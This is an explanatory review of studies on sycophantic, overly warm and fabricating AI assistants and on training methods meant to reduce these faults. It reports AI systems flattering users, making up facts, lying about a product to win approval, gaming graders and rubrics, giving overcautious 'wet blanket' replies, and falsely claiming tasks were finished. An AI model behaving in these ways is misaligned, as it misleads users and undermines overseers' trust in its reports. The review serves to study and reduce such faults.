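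The researchers assigned each person to one version at random. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday and then rated it from 0 to 100. After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen by about 0.17 points per session, and ratings of the distant ones had risen by 0.19. So about half of the narrowing came from people getting used to a model that had seemed cold at first.

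Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences of the kind developers train on overestimate people's long-run approval of this behaviour. The preference weakened over the month but did not reverse. If the trend had continued linearly, users would have had no preference between the two kinds of model after about eleven more sessions, by which time the trial had ended. A developer who collected these ratings on day 20 instead of day one would still have rewarded warmth, but less strongly.

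People did not find the warm models more helpful than the distant ones at any stage. The trial also showed that how much people like an assistant can differ from how much they want to keep it. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. This sadness grew over the month, and faster with the warm models, although most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

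The researchers estimated trends from each person's ratings and found that 23 per cent of participants liked their model less over time but became sadder about parting from it. Ratings vary from day to day, so some people would show this pattern by chance even if nothing had changed. The comparison between versions of the model is better evidence. About one more person in every 23 showed the pattern with a warm model than with a distant one (one-sided p = 0.025).

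Overall, 59 per cent of participants came to like their model more during the month. This is some evidence against the idea that people find an assistant more irritating as they get used to it, but participants used their model for only a few minutes a day. Someone who works with an assistant for hours will encounter its habits much more often.

The trial can't show whether people tired of the friendliness or of the agreement that came with it. In separate tests, raising the vector's strength from one extreme to the other increased the model's sycophancy score from 37 to 89 per cent, but participants used a narrower range of strengths.

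### Agreement may wear better

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) separated agreement from tone by giving three assistants identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. One assistant supported the user's views, one questioned them, and one stayed neutral. The 1,364 participants included a group that used no assistant. The rest discussed personal matters with their assigned assistant every other day for three weeks.

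People who used the sycophantic assistant felt better understood from the start than people who used the neutral one. The feeling grew in both groups over the three weeks, but faster with the sycophantic assistant. It cannot have grown because the assistants had learned more about the user, since they kept no memory of earlier conversations. Other ratings, such as mood after a conversation, stayed flat or fell slightly.

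In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the feeling of being understood declined over the month with every version, and fastest with the warm ones. The two teams asked different questions of people in different countries, which may explain why their results conflict. People may also tire of an assistant's manner but not of its support. Jokes and shows of emotion become familiar, but agreement can seem new each time because it is about whatever the user has just said.

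At the end of the trial, participants rated how much their assistant had validated and challenged them, and their ratings matched the trial's design. So people can notice the support and still feel understood, although no participant saw how their assistant treated other people.

The trial also found that people who used the sycophantic assistant were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social life than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though both groups spent about the same amount of time with others. A participant could not have noticed this effect in herself, because she had no way to know how satisfied she would have been after three weeks with the neutral assistant. The researchers could estimate the effect only by comparing hundreds of people.

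### How people rate a conversation at the time

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked at Anthropic, studied ordinary use rather than a trial, in which participants know they are being studied. For *Who's in Charge?*, they used a program to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations without showing researchers the raw text. They looked for conversations that might leave a user with false beliefs, or in which Claude made moral judgements or personal decisions on the user's behalf. Even the most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

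In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. Where the risk was false beliefs, Claude had usually contributed by validating the user's ideas and rarely by making something up. The users tended to ask for validation, build on it and ask again, so the risk usually grew as the conversation went on. Few of them checked the belief against anything outside the chat. A long conversation gave these users more evidence of Claude's habits, but it also got them more caught up in the belief.

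The program also found a small number of cases in which users seemed to have been harmed. In about 50 cases, people had sent a message that Claude had drafted or coached them on, often to a partner or relative. Many regretted it at once and complained that the message didn't sound like them. In another 50 or so, people had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship, and most of them still held the belief.

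A likely reason for the difference is that a message has a recipient, who may answer angrily within minutes. Someone who has become convinced that the police are watching her gets no such response, particularly if she takes every odd event as confirmation. But the program could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so people who changed their minds a month later and didn't tell Claude would still count as believers.

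High ratings don't prove that users gave a thumbs-up because of validation. Only some users press the button, and people in an intense conversation may press it for other reasons. Sharma and colleagues suggest that some people may want to defer to the assistant. Still, a developer who rewarded these votes without checking the reasons for them would be rewarding conversations that the researchers consider risky.

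### People who leave and models that change

Average ratings can rise over time without anyone changing their mind, because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 100 people try an assistant and rate it 60 on average, but 30 of them find its manner grating and rate it 30. If those 30 leave, the average among the remaining 70 rises to about 73. A developer who follows only active users would see satisfaction grow and miss that the assistant had driven away nearly a third of the people who tried it.

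Trials can lose people in the same way. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of ChatGPT by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked people to use it for at least five minutes a day, by text or by voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 were in the final analysis. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days running, averaged fewer than ten messages a session or returned a survey too late. These rules are sensible for measuring the effects of regular use, but they would also have excluded participants who stopped using ChatGPT because they grew tired of its manner.

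The main outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month somewhat worse off on all four. The researchers had not assigned the amount of time, so lonelier people may have talked to it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so changes over the month might reflect the season. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day and hardly varied over the four weeks, which suggests that most participants did what the study asked and little more.

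Kirk and colleagues kept far more of their participants. About 91 per cent of those who had at least one conversation finished the month, and no version of the assistant lost significantly more people than another. They paid everyone by the hour, so bored participants had a reason to stay and report their boredom. That makes their finding about fading appeal more trustworthy, although outside a trial such people might have stopped using the assistant.

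They also used one fixed model. Researchers who study a commercial assistant risk mistaking the effects of an update for a change in its users. In the Claude.ai ratings, risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released new models. The researchers could not tell whether the new models caused the increase or whether different people had started to leave ratings.

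Even a fixed model doesn't solve this completely. Kirk and colleagues collected their data between April and June 2025, during which OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. The public row about flattery could have made people less patient with a warm chatbot in particular, and random assignment would not remove that effect.

### What one person can find out

The students in the study by Jain and colleagues asked 90 questions in two weeks. A phrase that opens 30 per cent of answers would appear 27 times in that period, and almost anyone would notice it.

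Excessive agreement is much harder for the same student to detect. If the assistant takes her side in all five quarrels, she can't tell whether it agreed too much unless she knows which ones she was wrong about, and that is what she was asking. Jain and colleagues could measure sycophancy only because they chose quarrels that other people had already judged.

She could ask the assistant about the same quarrel again with its memory switched off. If it now criticises her, the profile may have influenced the first answer. One attempt would often miss this, since a model's answers vary anyway. At the estimated rates of sycophancy for Claude Sonnet 4, 69 per cent with a profile and 36 per cent without, the assistant would support her with memory and criticise her without it in only 44 per cent of such comparisons. She could also describe the quarrel from her brother's side and see whether the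 assistant agrees with him too, which would reveal an assistant that flatters people with or without a profile.

These trials provide only weak evidence about how discovering a fabricated source affects a user's trust, because participants mostly discussed personal problems, policy debates or subjects of general interest and had little reason to check sources.

Surveys of long-term users might reliably rank irritating phrases, but like complaints, they would undercount agreement that people took for good judgement. The main results of these trials concern warmth, support and attachment, so they don't cover verbal tics either. A direct test of verbal tics would give people assistants that differ only in how often they open with the same phrase, say in 5, 30 or 90 per cent of answers. The researchers would ask people for a rating every day and ask once a week what had begun to annoy them, without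 mentioning the phrase. They would also have to keep asking the people who quit.

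## Trials that widen what is judged

Studies of users can show which faults bother people over time, but finding out why a fault survives training requires changing the training. Showing the judge more should reduce a flaw that persists because the judge sees too little, but not one that persists because the judge rates it highly.

Few trials isolate the effect of showing the judge more material. Most use models as judges because people would be too slow, and many change the scoring rule along with the material. A remedy can also work without addressing the cause. For example, a user can get varied jokes by asking for five at once. The most informative comparisons keep the judge's standards the same and only add information.

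### Several answers at once

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed how a developer picks the pairs of responses for DPO. The model writes a pool of responses to one prompt, and a reward model scores each of them. Ordinary DPO then pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The new method, DivPO, selects a group of high-scoring responses and a group of low-scoring ones. It marks the rarest response in the high-scoring group as preferred and the most ordinary response in the low-scoring group as rejected. A threshold, ρ, sets how wide the two groups are, and when it is zero, DivPO is the same as DPO.

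One test asked for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. Llama 3.1 8B, the starting model, chose the name "Astrid" more than one time in ten. GPT-4o's answers varied even less, with about 255 different names, 74 cities and 38 occupations in 10,000 answers. The researchers trained Llama with DPO and, separately, with DivPO, drawing new responses from the model as it learned. An average of 8.5 per cent of the names, cities and occupations were unique after DPO, compared with 54.1 per cent after DivPO. Both versions kept to the format more than 99 per cent of the time.

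Every correctly formatted answer in this test earned the same reward, so a preference for "Astrid" cannot explain why DPO left so little variety. When the researchers instead used a fixed set of responses from the starting model, 20.4 per cent of answers were unique after DPO. This fits the drift that Sinha and colleagues described, in which a model trained on its own output favours the answers it already produces most often.

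Increasing variety reduced quality more when quality was a matter of degree. The researchers asked for five words that might appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30 per cent, the lists from DivPO were 74.6 per cent more varied than those from DPO, but their quality score was 6.4 per cent lower. When the original Llama turned the lists into paragraph-long stories, the gain in variety shrank. Sixteen stories with the same title contained an average of 814 different words with DivPO, compared with 708 with DPO. Setting ρ to 50 per cent raised the average to 921, but the quality score fell below that of stories based on the original Llama's own lists.

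Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put variety into the reward itself. Their method, Darling, has the model write eight responses to a prompt and uses a classifier to find those that say essentially the same thing. The reward is

reward(yᵢ) = quality(yᵢ) × diversity(yᵢ)

where diversity is the share of the other responses that differ from yᵢ. If two of four jokes about programming play on the two meanings of "bug", each of them differs from two of the other three, so its diversity is 2/3. The remaining two jokes each score 1.

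This reward depends on how often the model gives each response, which a score for a single response can't take into account. Suppose only two jokes are possible, with qualities of 1 and 0.8, and the model tells the better one with probability p. The better joke's average reward is 1 − p, and the other's is 0.8p. These are equal when p is 0.56, and training pushes p back towards that point from either side. A reward for quality alone, without a KL penalty, would push p to 1.

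The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 prompts from real users, and a reward model supplied the quality score. For comparison, they used GRPO, a standard method that makes responses more likely if they score above their group's average. GPT-4o judged the comparisons behind the win rates in the table.

| Reward used in training | General win rate | Creative-writing win rate | Distinct answers per prompt |
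|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| Quality only, standard GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality only, without rescaling | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × unshared four-word sequences | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| Quality × distinct meaning (Darling) | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

The third row matters because Darling also drops a step of GRPO that rescales the scores within each group. When all eight responses score about the same, rescaling magnifies tiny differences, which is another way a slight preference can grow into a habit. Compared with GRPO without that step, Darling is only slightly better in quality but still produces more than twice as many distinct answers.

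The same reward model, with whatever human taste it had learned, was compatible with either 2.28 or 5.49 distinct answers, so an assistant did not have to repeat itself to score well. This partly supports the explanation that repetition survives because raters of single responses cannot see it. The support is only partial because the researchers rewarded variety directly. They did not show people batches of answers and find that they chose the varied ones.

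Neither method targets repeated opening phrases. Darling's classifier compares meanings, so eight different answers that all begin "That's a great question" can count as eight distinct answers. The version that counts four-word sequences would detect the phrase, but a 200-word answer contains 197 of them, so sharing one lowers the diversity score by only half a percentage point. Both versions also compare answers to a single prompt, while a regular user sees the phrase across many prompts.

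In mathematics, the model trained with word-sequence counts often earned the diversity reward by writing in another language or remarking on how hard the problem was. It solved 22.5 per cent of competition problems at the first attempt, compared with 23.4 per cent after training for quality alone and 26.9 per cent with Darling.

Even when Darling succeeds, it can introduce a new fault. One prompt asked for a single shop to try for a leather wallet and said the user didn't need to hear the whole thought process. A larger Llama model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with Darling, it named three different shops in four answers, but each answer included a long justification the user had said they didn't need.

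### Narrowing that starts before anyone judges

Raters do not cause all of the lost variety. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a base model learns to imitate example answers. In two families of models, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after the developers' further training the reverse was generally true. The researchers suggest that larger models copy the narrow range of the examples more closely. In the researchers' own training runs, adding more examples also reduced variety.

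They tested the explanation with short stories labelled by topic. They built training sets of about 200,000 stories each, covering 5, 14 or 48 topics, and models trained on more topics wrote stories on a wider variety of topics. No rater compared anything in this experiment, so raters' blindness or taste can't explain the result.

Their remedy separates what a response is about from how the model writes it. During the initial training on general text, they put short tags before each passage, describing features such as its topic, setting and characters. During fine-tuning, the model learns to write each example answer after reading its tags, but gets almost no training in producing the tags themselves. When someone later asks for a story, the model first writes its own tags, drawing on the range of subjects in the general text, and then writes a story to match.

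The researchers measured the entropy of eight features of the stories, such as genre and location. Higher entropy means more variety. The table gives the average, and its last column shows how much of the loss of variety from ordinary fine-tuning the tags prevented.

| Model size | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with tags | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
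| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

Average accuracy on standard tests stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of ordinary fine-tuning. The drawback is that another model has to tag the general text before training begins, so a developer cannot fully repair a finished model this way. When the researchers tried the method on a 1-billion-parameter model that had never learned from tagged text, it scored 7.06, much closer to the result of ordinary fine-tuning.

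The tags describe content, and the wording comes from the example answers. A model trained this way may write about Baghdad instead of a girl called Alice but still use every stock phrase in the examples.

### The rest of the conversation

A judge can also look further along a single conversation. *CollabLLM*, whose subject is assistants that respond too passively, scores a reply by what it leads to. Its "multiturn-aware reward" can be written as

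reward(reply) = average of R*(whole conversation, given the user's goal)

with the average running over simulated continuations of the conversation. *CollabLLM* (2025) lists two things that a developer needs to calculate this: a way to score a whole conversation, R*, and a way to generate plausible continuations.

In the bakery example, one reply praises the plan and another asks what the rent will be. A rater who sees only these replies may prefer the praise. But if a simulated user goes on to discuss her budget and finds she can't afford the rent, the question will have helped her sooner, and a score for reaching a workable plan would reflect that.

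Whether the extra turns help depends on the choice of R*. If R* measures how satisfied the user is at the end, judging more turns could make flattery worse, since users of Claude.ai tended to rate risky conversations highly. Seeing the whole conversation corrects the errors of a judge who couldn't tell where a reply would lead, but not those of a judge who enjoys being agreed with. A developer could distinguish these two problems by giving the same judge single replies and then full conversations, and comparing the judge's choices.

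The simulation takes a lot of computation. For one prompt at one turn, with eight candidate replies, three continuations of each and two further exchanges per continuation, models have to write 48 user messages and 48 answers before a judge scores 24 conversations. The simulated user may also be more patient than a real one, or share the assistant's mistakes. The reward still covers only one conversation at a time.

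### After the purchase

Sometimes people learn that advice was bad only by acting on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had judges rate an assistant after seeing a simulated outcome. They compared two ways of estimating what a conversation is worth to a user. The foresight value is the result the judge expects after reading the assistant's advice. The hindsight value is the result a separate model predicts for the user's decision without reading the advice.

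Suppose a shopper must have a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. The researchers score buying nothing as 0, buying an unsuitable set as −1, and buying the cheapest suitable set as 1. The assistant claims that one set has 8K, and the shopper is 90 per cent sure that this is true and that no suitable set is cheaper. The lie's foresight value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1, or 0.8. If the assistant answers honestly, she buys nothing and the answer scores 0, so a judge who relies on foresight rewards the lie. In hindsight, the lie scores −1 and the honest answer still scores 0.

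The separate model may predict outcomes badly, but its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by making the television sound better.

The researchers trained small Llama models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and university courses, with 10,000 training comparisons for each setting. A larger Llama model simulated the customers and the outcomes, and judged the conversations. In the main shopping experiment, training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction while the real value to the customer fell below zero. Training on hindsight ratings raised both.

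The researchers then had 200 people try two of the models, 100 per model. Each person received a requirement to meet and a list of products with hidden features. They asked the chatbot about the feature or the price, chose whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return what they had bought.

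| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, and the gap of 0.05 is well within chance. Once they knew it, they rated one chatbot over a point higher than the other. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating did not correlate significantly with the real value of the advice. This is the strongest evidence for blindness among the trials here, because people's ratings changed when they learned a fact they had lacked.

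It is also a favourable case, because the requirement was explicit, the outcome was clear, and nobody had a reason to enjoy being misled about a television. Someone who wants to hear that she was right to shout at her brother may not get such a clear result, or may not accept it. The two models' scores on TrustLLM, a general benchmark, suggest that the difference between these cases matters. Hindsight training raised the average score for avoiding hallucination from 0.44 to 0.50, but a measure of sycophancy, where lower is better, fell only from 0.685 to 0.667. Training on immediate ratings made both scores slightly worse, at 0.43 and 0.700.

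People who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so they could not mark down a chatbot that had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase. Hindsight of this kind might therefore encourage too much caution. In the shopping test, a judge could also have caught the false claim about 8K without a simulation, by checking the list of product features that the chatbot could see. Simulation is more useful when nobody has such a list, but it is also hardest then. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture decisions whose effects unfold in several stages, such as the decision to open a bakery.

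### A grader that looks things up

Raters can miss fabricated facts when they haven't read the documents that contradict them. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a grader that receives some of these documents. A program retrieves the documents most similar to the question and answer, and a language model checks whether they contradict the answer. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any, even if the answer is mostly correct. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it isn't penalised.

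An all-or-nothing reward can favour short answers, but the KL penalty limits this effect. If each claim has a 95 per cent chance of being right, an answer with ten claims is free of errors 60 per cent of the time, and one with three claims 86 per cent. By the formula for the optimum, two error-free answers keep the relative proportions they had in the base model. Even very strong training could therefore make the short answers at most 1.43 times as common, relative to the long ones, as before (0.86 divided by 0.60). For the same reason, this reward does not change how common a verbal tic is if it appears equally often in correct and incorrect answers.

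A contradiction check may also miss the invented paper on sleep and memory. No document is likely to state that the paper doesn't exist, so the retrieved pages may not mention it. To catch it, a grader has to look for evidence that the paper exists, as a rater does when she searches the journal's index for the title.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) tests a reward that covers the share of claims that are correct, the amount of detail, and relevance to the question. The researchers had found that models trained to reason at length hallucinated substantially more in long answers. If the reward covered only accuracy, a model could raise its score by saying very little or by reciting safe facts about something else. The reward combines VeriScore, an automatic measure of factuality in long answers, with a model's judgement of the answer. Across six benchmarks, the hallucination rate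 fell by 23.1 percentage points and the level of detail rose by more than 20 per cent.

Fabrication fell, and evasion did not replace it. We would expect this if fabrication persists because ordinary graders don't check facts. The trial doesn't prove that explanation, because the new reward also explicitly penalises wrong guesses, so both the grader's information and its scoring rule changed. To isolate the effect of the information, the researchers would need a grader with the same rule but no access to evidence.

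If a developer trains on 10,000 prompts, with eight answers to each and ten claims in each answer, people would need more than 26,000 hours to check all 800,000 claims at two minutes each. A program is much faster, but *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) maintains that even automatic searches during training take too many resources. It replaces them with a checklist of facts prepared beforehand and a reward model that estimates whether each claim is true.

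The checklist rewards an answer for covering what matters, and the reward model discourages false claims. Both draw on facts that the base model has already learned and the researchers have verified, so training should favour learned facts over guesses. But some of the original problem returns when an answer makes a claim that isn't on the checklist. The reward then depends on a model's judgment, and that model may rate a plausible invention highly, as a hurried person would.

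### Many conversations in one audit

A developer can also run thousands of conversations and look at the average. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's main test of this kind, describes 2,300 sessions per model based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. According to the summary, one model acts as an investigator and can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tool results, supply the start of the tested model's reply, and rewind the conversation to try something else. A separate model then scores the tested model's behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions.

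The fall in sycophancy mentioned earlier, from 1.77 out of 10 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.60 for Opus 5.5, comes from a larger audit with about 4,000 investigations of each model. If the investigations were independent, the fall would be unlikely to be due to chance, because it would be about three standard errors even with the widest spread of scores these averages allow. But investigations that share a scenario are not fully independent, so the true margin is probably smaller.

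The average doesn't show how the scores are distributed. The fall could mean that most replies became very slightly less flattering, or that the share of extremely flattering replies dropped from about 8.6 to 6.7 per cent while all the others stayed at the minimum. Users would notice these changes differently. Anthropic ran the audit on its own models. Two successive models also differ in many ways, so the result can't show whether a wider view during training caused the improvement.

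An audit that scores each conversation separately would also miss the overuse of "Great question!", however many conversations it covered. To catch it, the audit would need to count the phrase across transcripts as well.

Other audits suggest that one fault can become less common as another becomes more common. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, published with the model, says that sycophancy and hallucination were "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but qualifies this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses. The name suggests responses that dampen the user's enthusiasm too much. An assistant that criticises every plan tells the woman with the bakery as little about hers as one that praises every plan, so developers need to audit both faults together.

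Progress can also reverse from one model to the next. Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit, but its card for the later Mythos 5.1 reports a slight regression from Opus 5 in overall misaligned behaviour. However, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs or to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

In 2025 Anthropic also used its auditing agent to test OpenAI's models. Anthropic found no model from either company egregiously misaligned, but it was somewhat concerned about harm from misuse and sycophancy in every model except OpenAI's o3. Auditing a competitor's models helps a company check its view of its own, though Anthropic still designed this test.

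### Judges with blind spots of their own

All these methods rely on automated judges, so they may replace one set of blind spots with another. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi objects that most of that model's system card consists of Claude's own evaluations. If Claude's standard for good advice includes a little too much reassurance, a Claude judge could approve the same excess in thousands of conversations, and a larger sample would make the results more precise without correcting the error.

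Small judges can fail in simpler ways. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that further training made their model judges more sensitive to story length and to which of two stories came first. They also tried to compare predictable and unpredictable stories of similar quality, but some of the methods that made one model's stories less predictable also broke them, leaving too few sound ones. A reward for rarity therefore needs a more reliable check on quality than a judge that favours length.

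A fixed judge becomes less reliable as training continues, because the assistant learns what that judge rewards. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had a model score stories against a rubric, a list of criteria for good writing. The scores rose almost to the maximum during training, but the stories did not consistently improve when another model compared them. The judge had the full list of criteria from the beginning, so giving it more to look for was not enough to prevent this.

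Their alternative introduces the criteria one at a time. For each prompt, a frozen copy of the original 4-billion-parameter model compares every pair of stories in a group on the current criteria, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 100 training steps, the researchers add a criterion, which gets half the weight while the earlier ones share the rest. By the time the assistant has learned to exploit the judge's reading of one criterion, another carries more weight.

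With a fixed rubric, the trained model's win rate against the original levelled off at about 55 to 65 per cent. With a changing rubric, it reached about 75 per cent after 1,300 steps, and the output stayed more varied, with an entropy ratio of 0.93 compared with 0.73. These results don't show that the order of the criteria caused the difference, because the fixed-rubric method also differed in using absolute scores instead of comparisons.

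Human readers also preferred the new stories to the original model's, in 70.5 per cent of comparisons. That makes it less likely that only model judges would see an improvement. But these readers compared stories in pairs, so they could have missed a name or phrase that recurred across the new ones.
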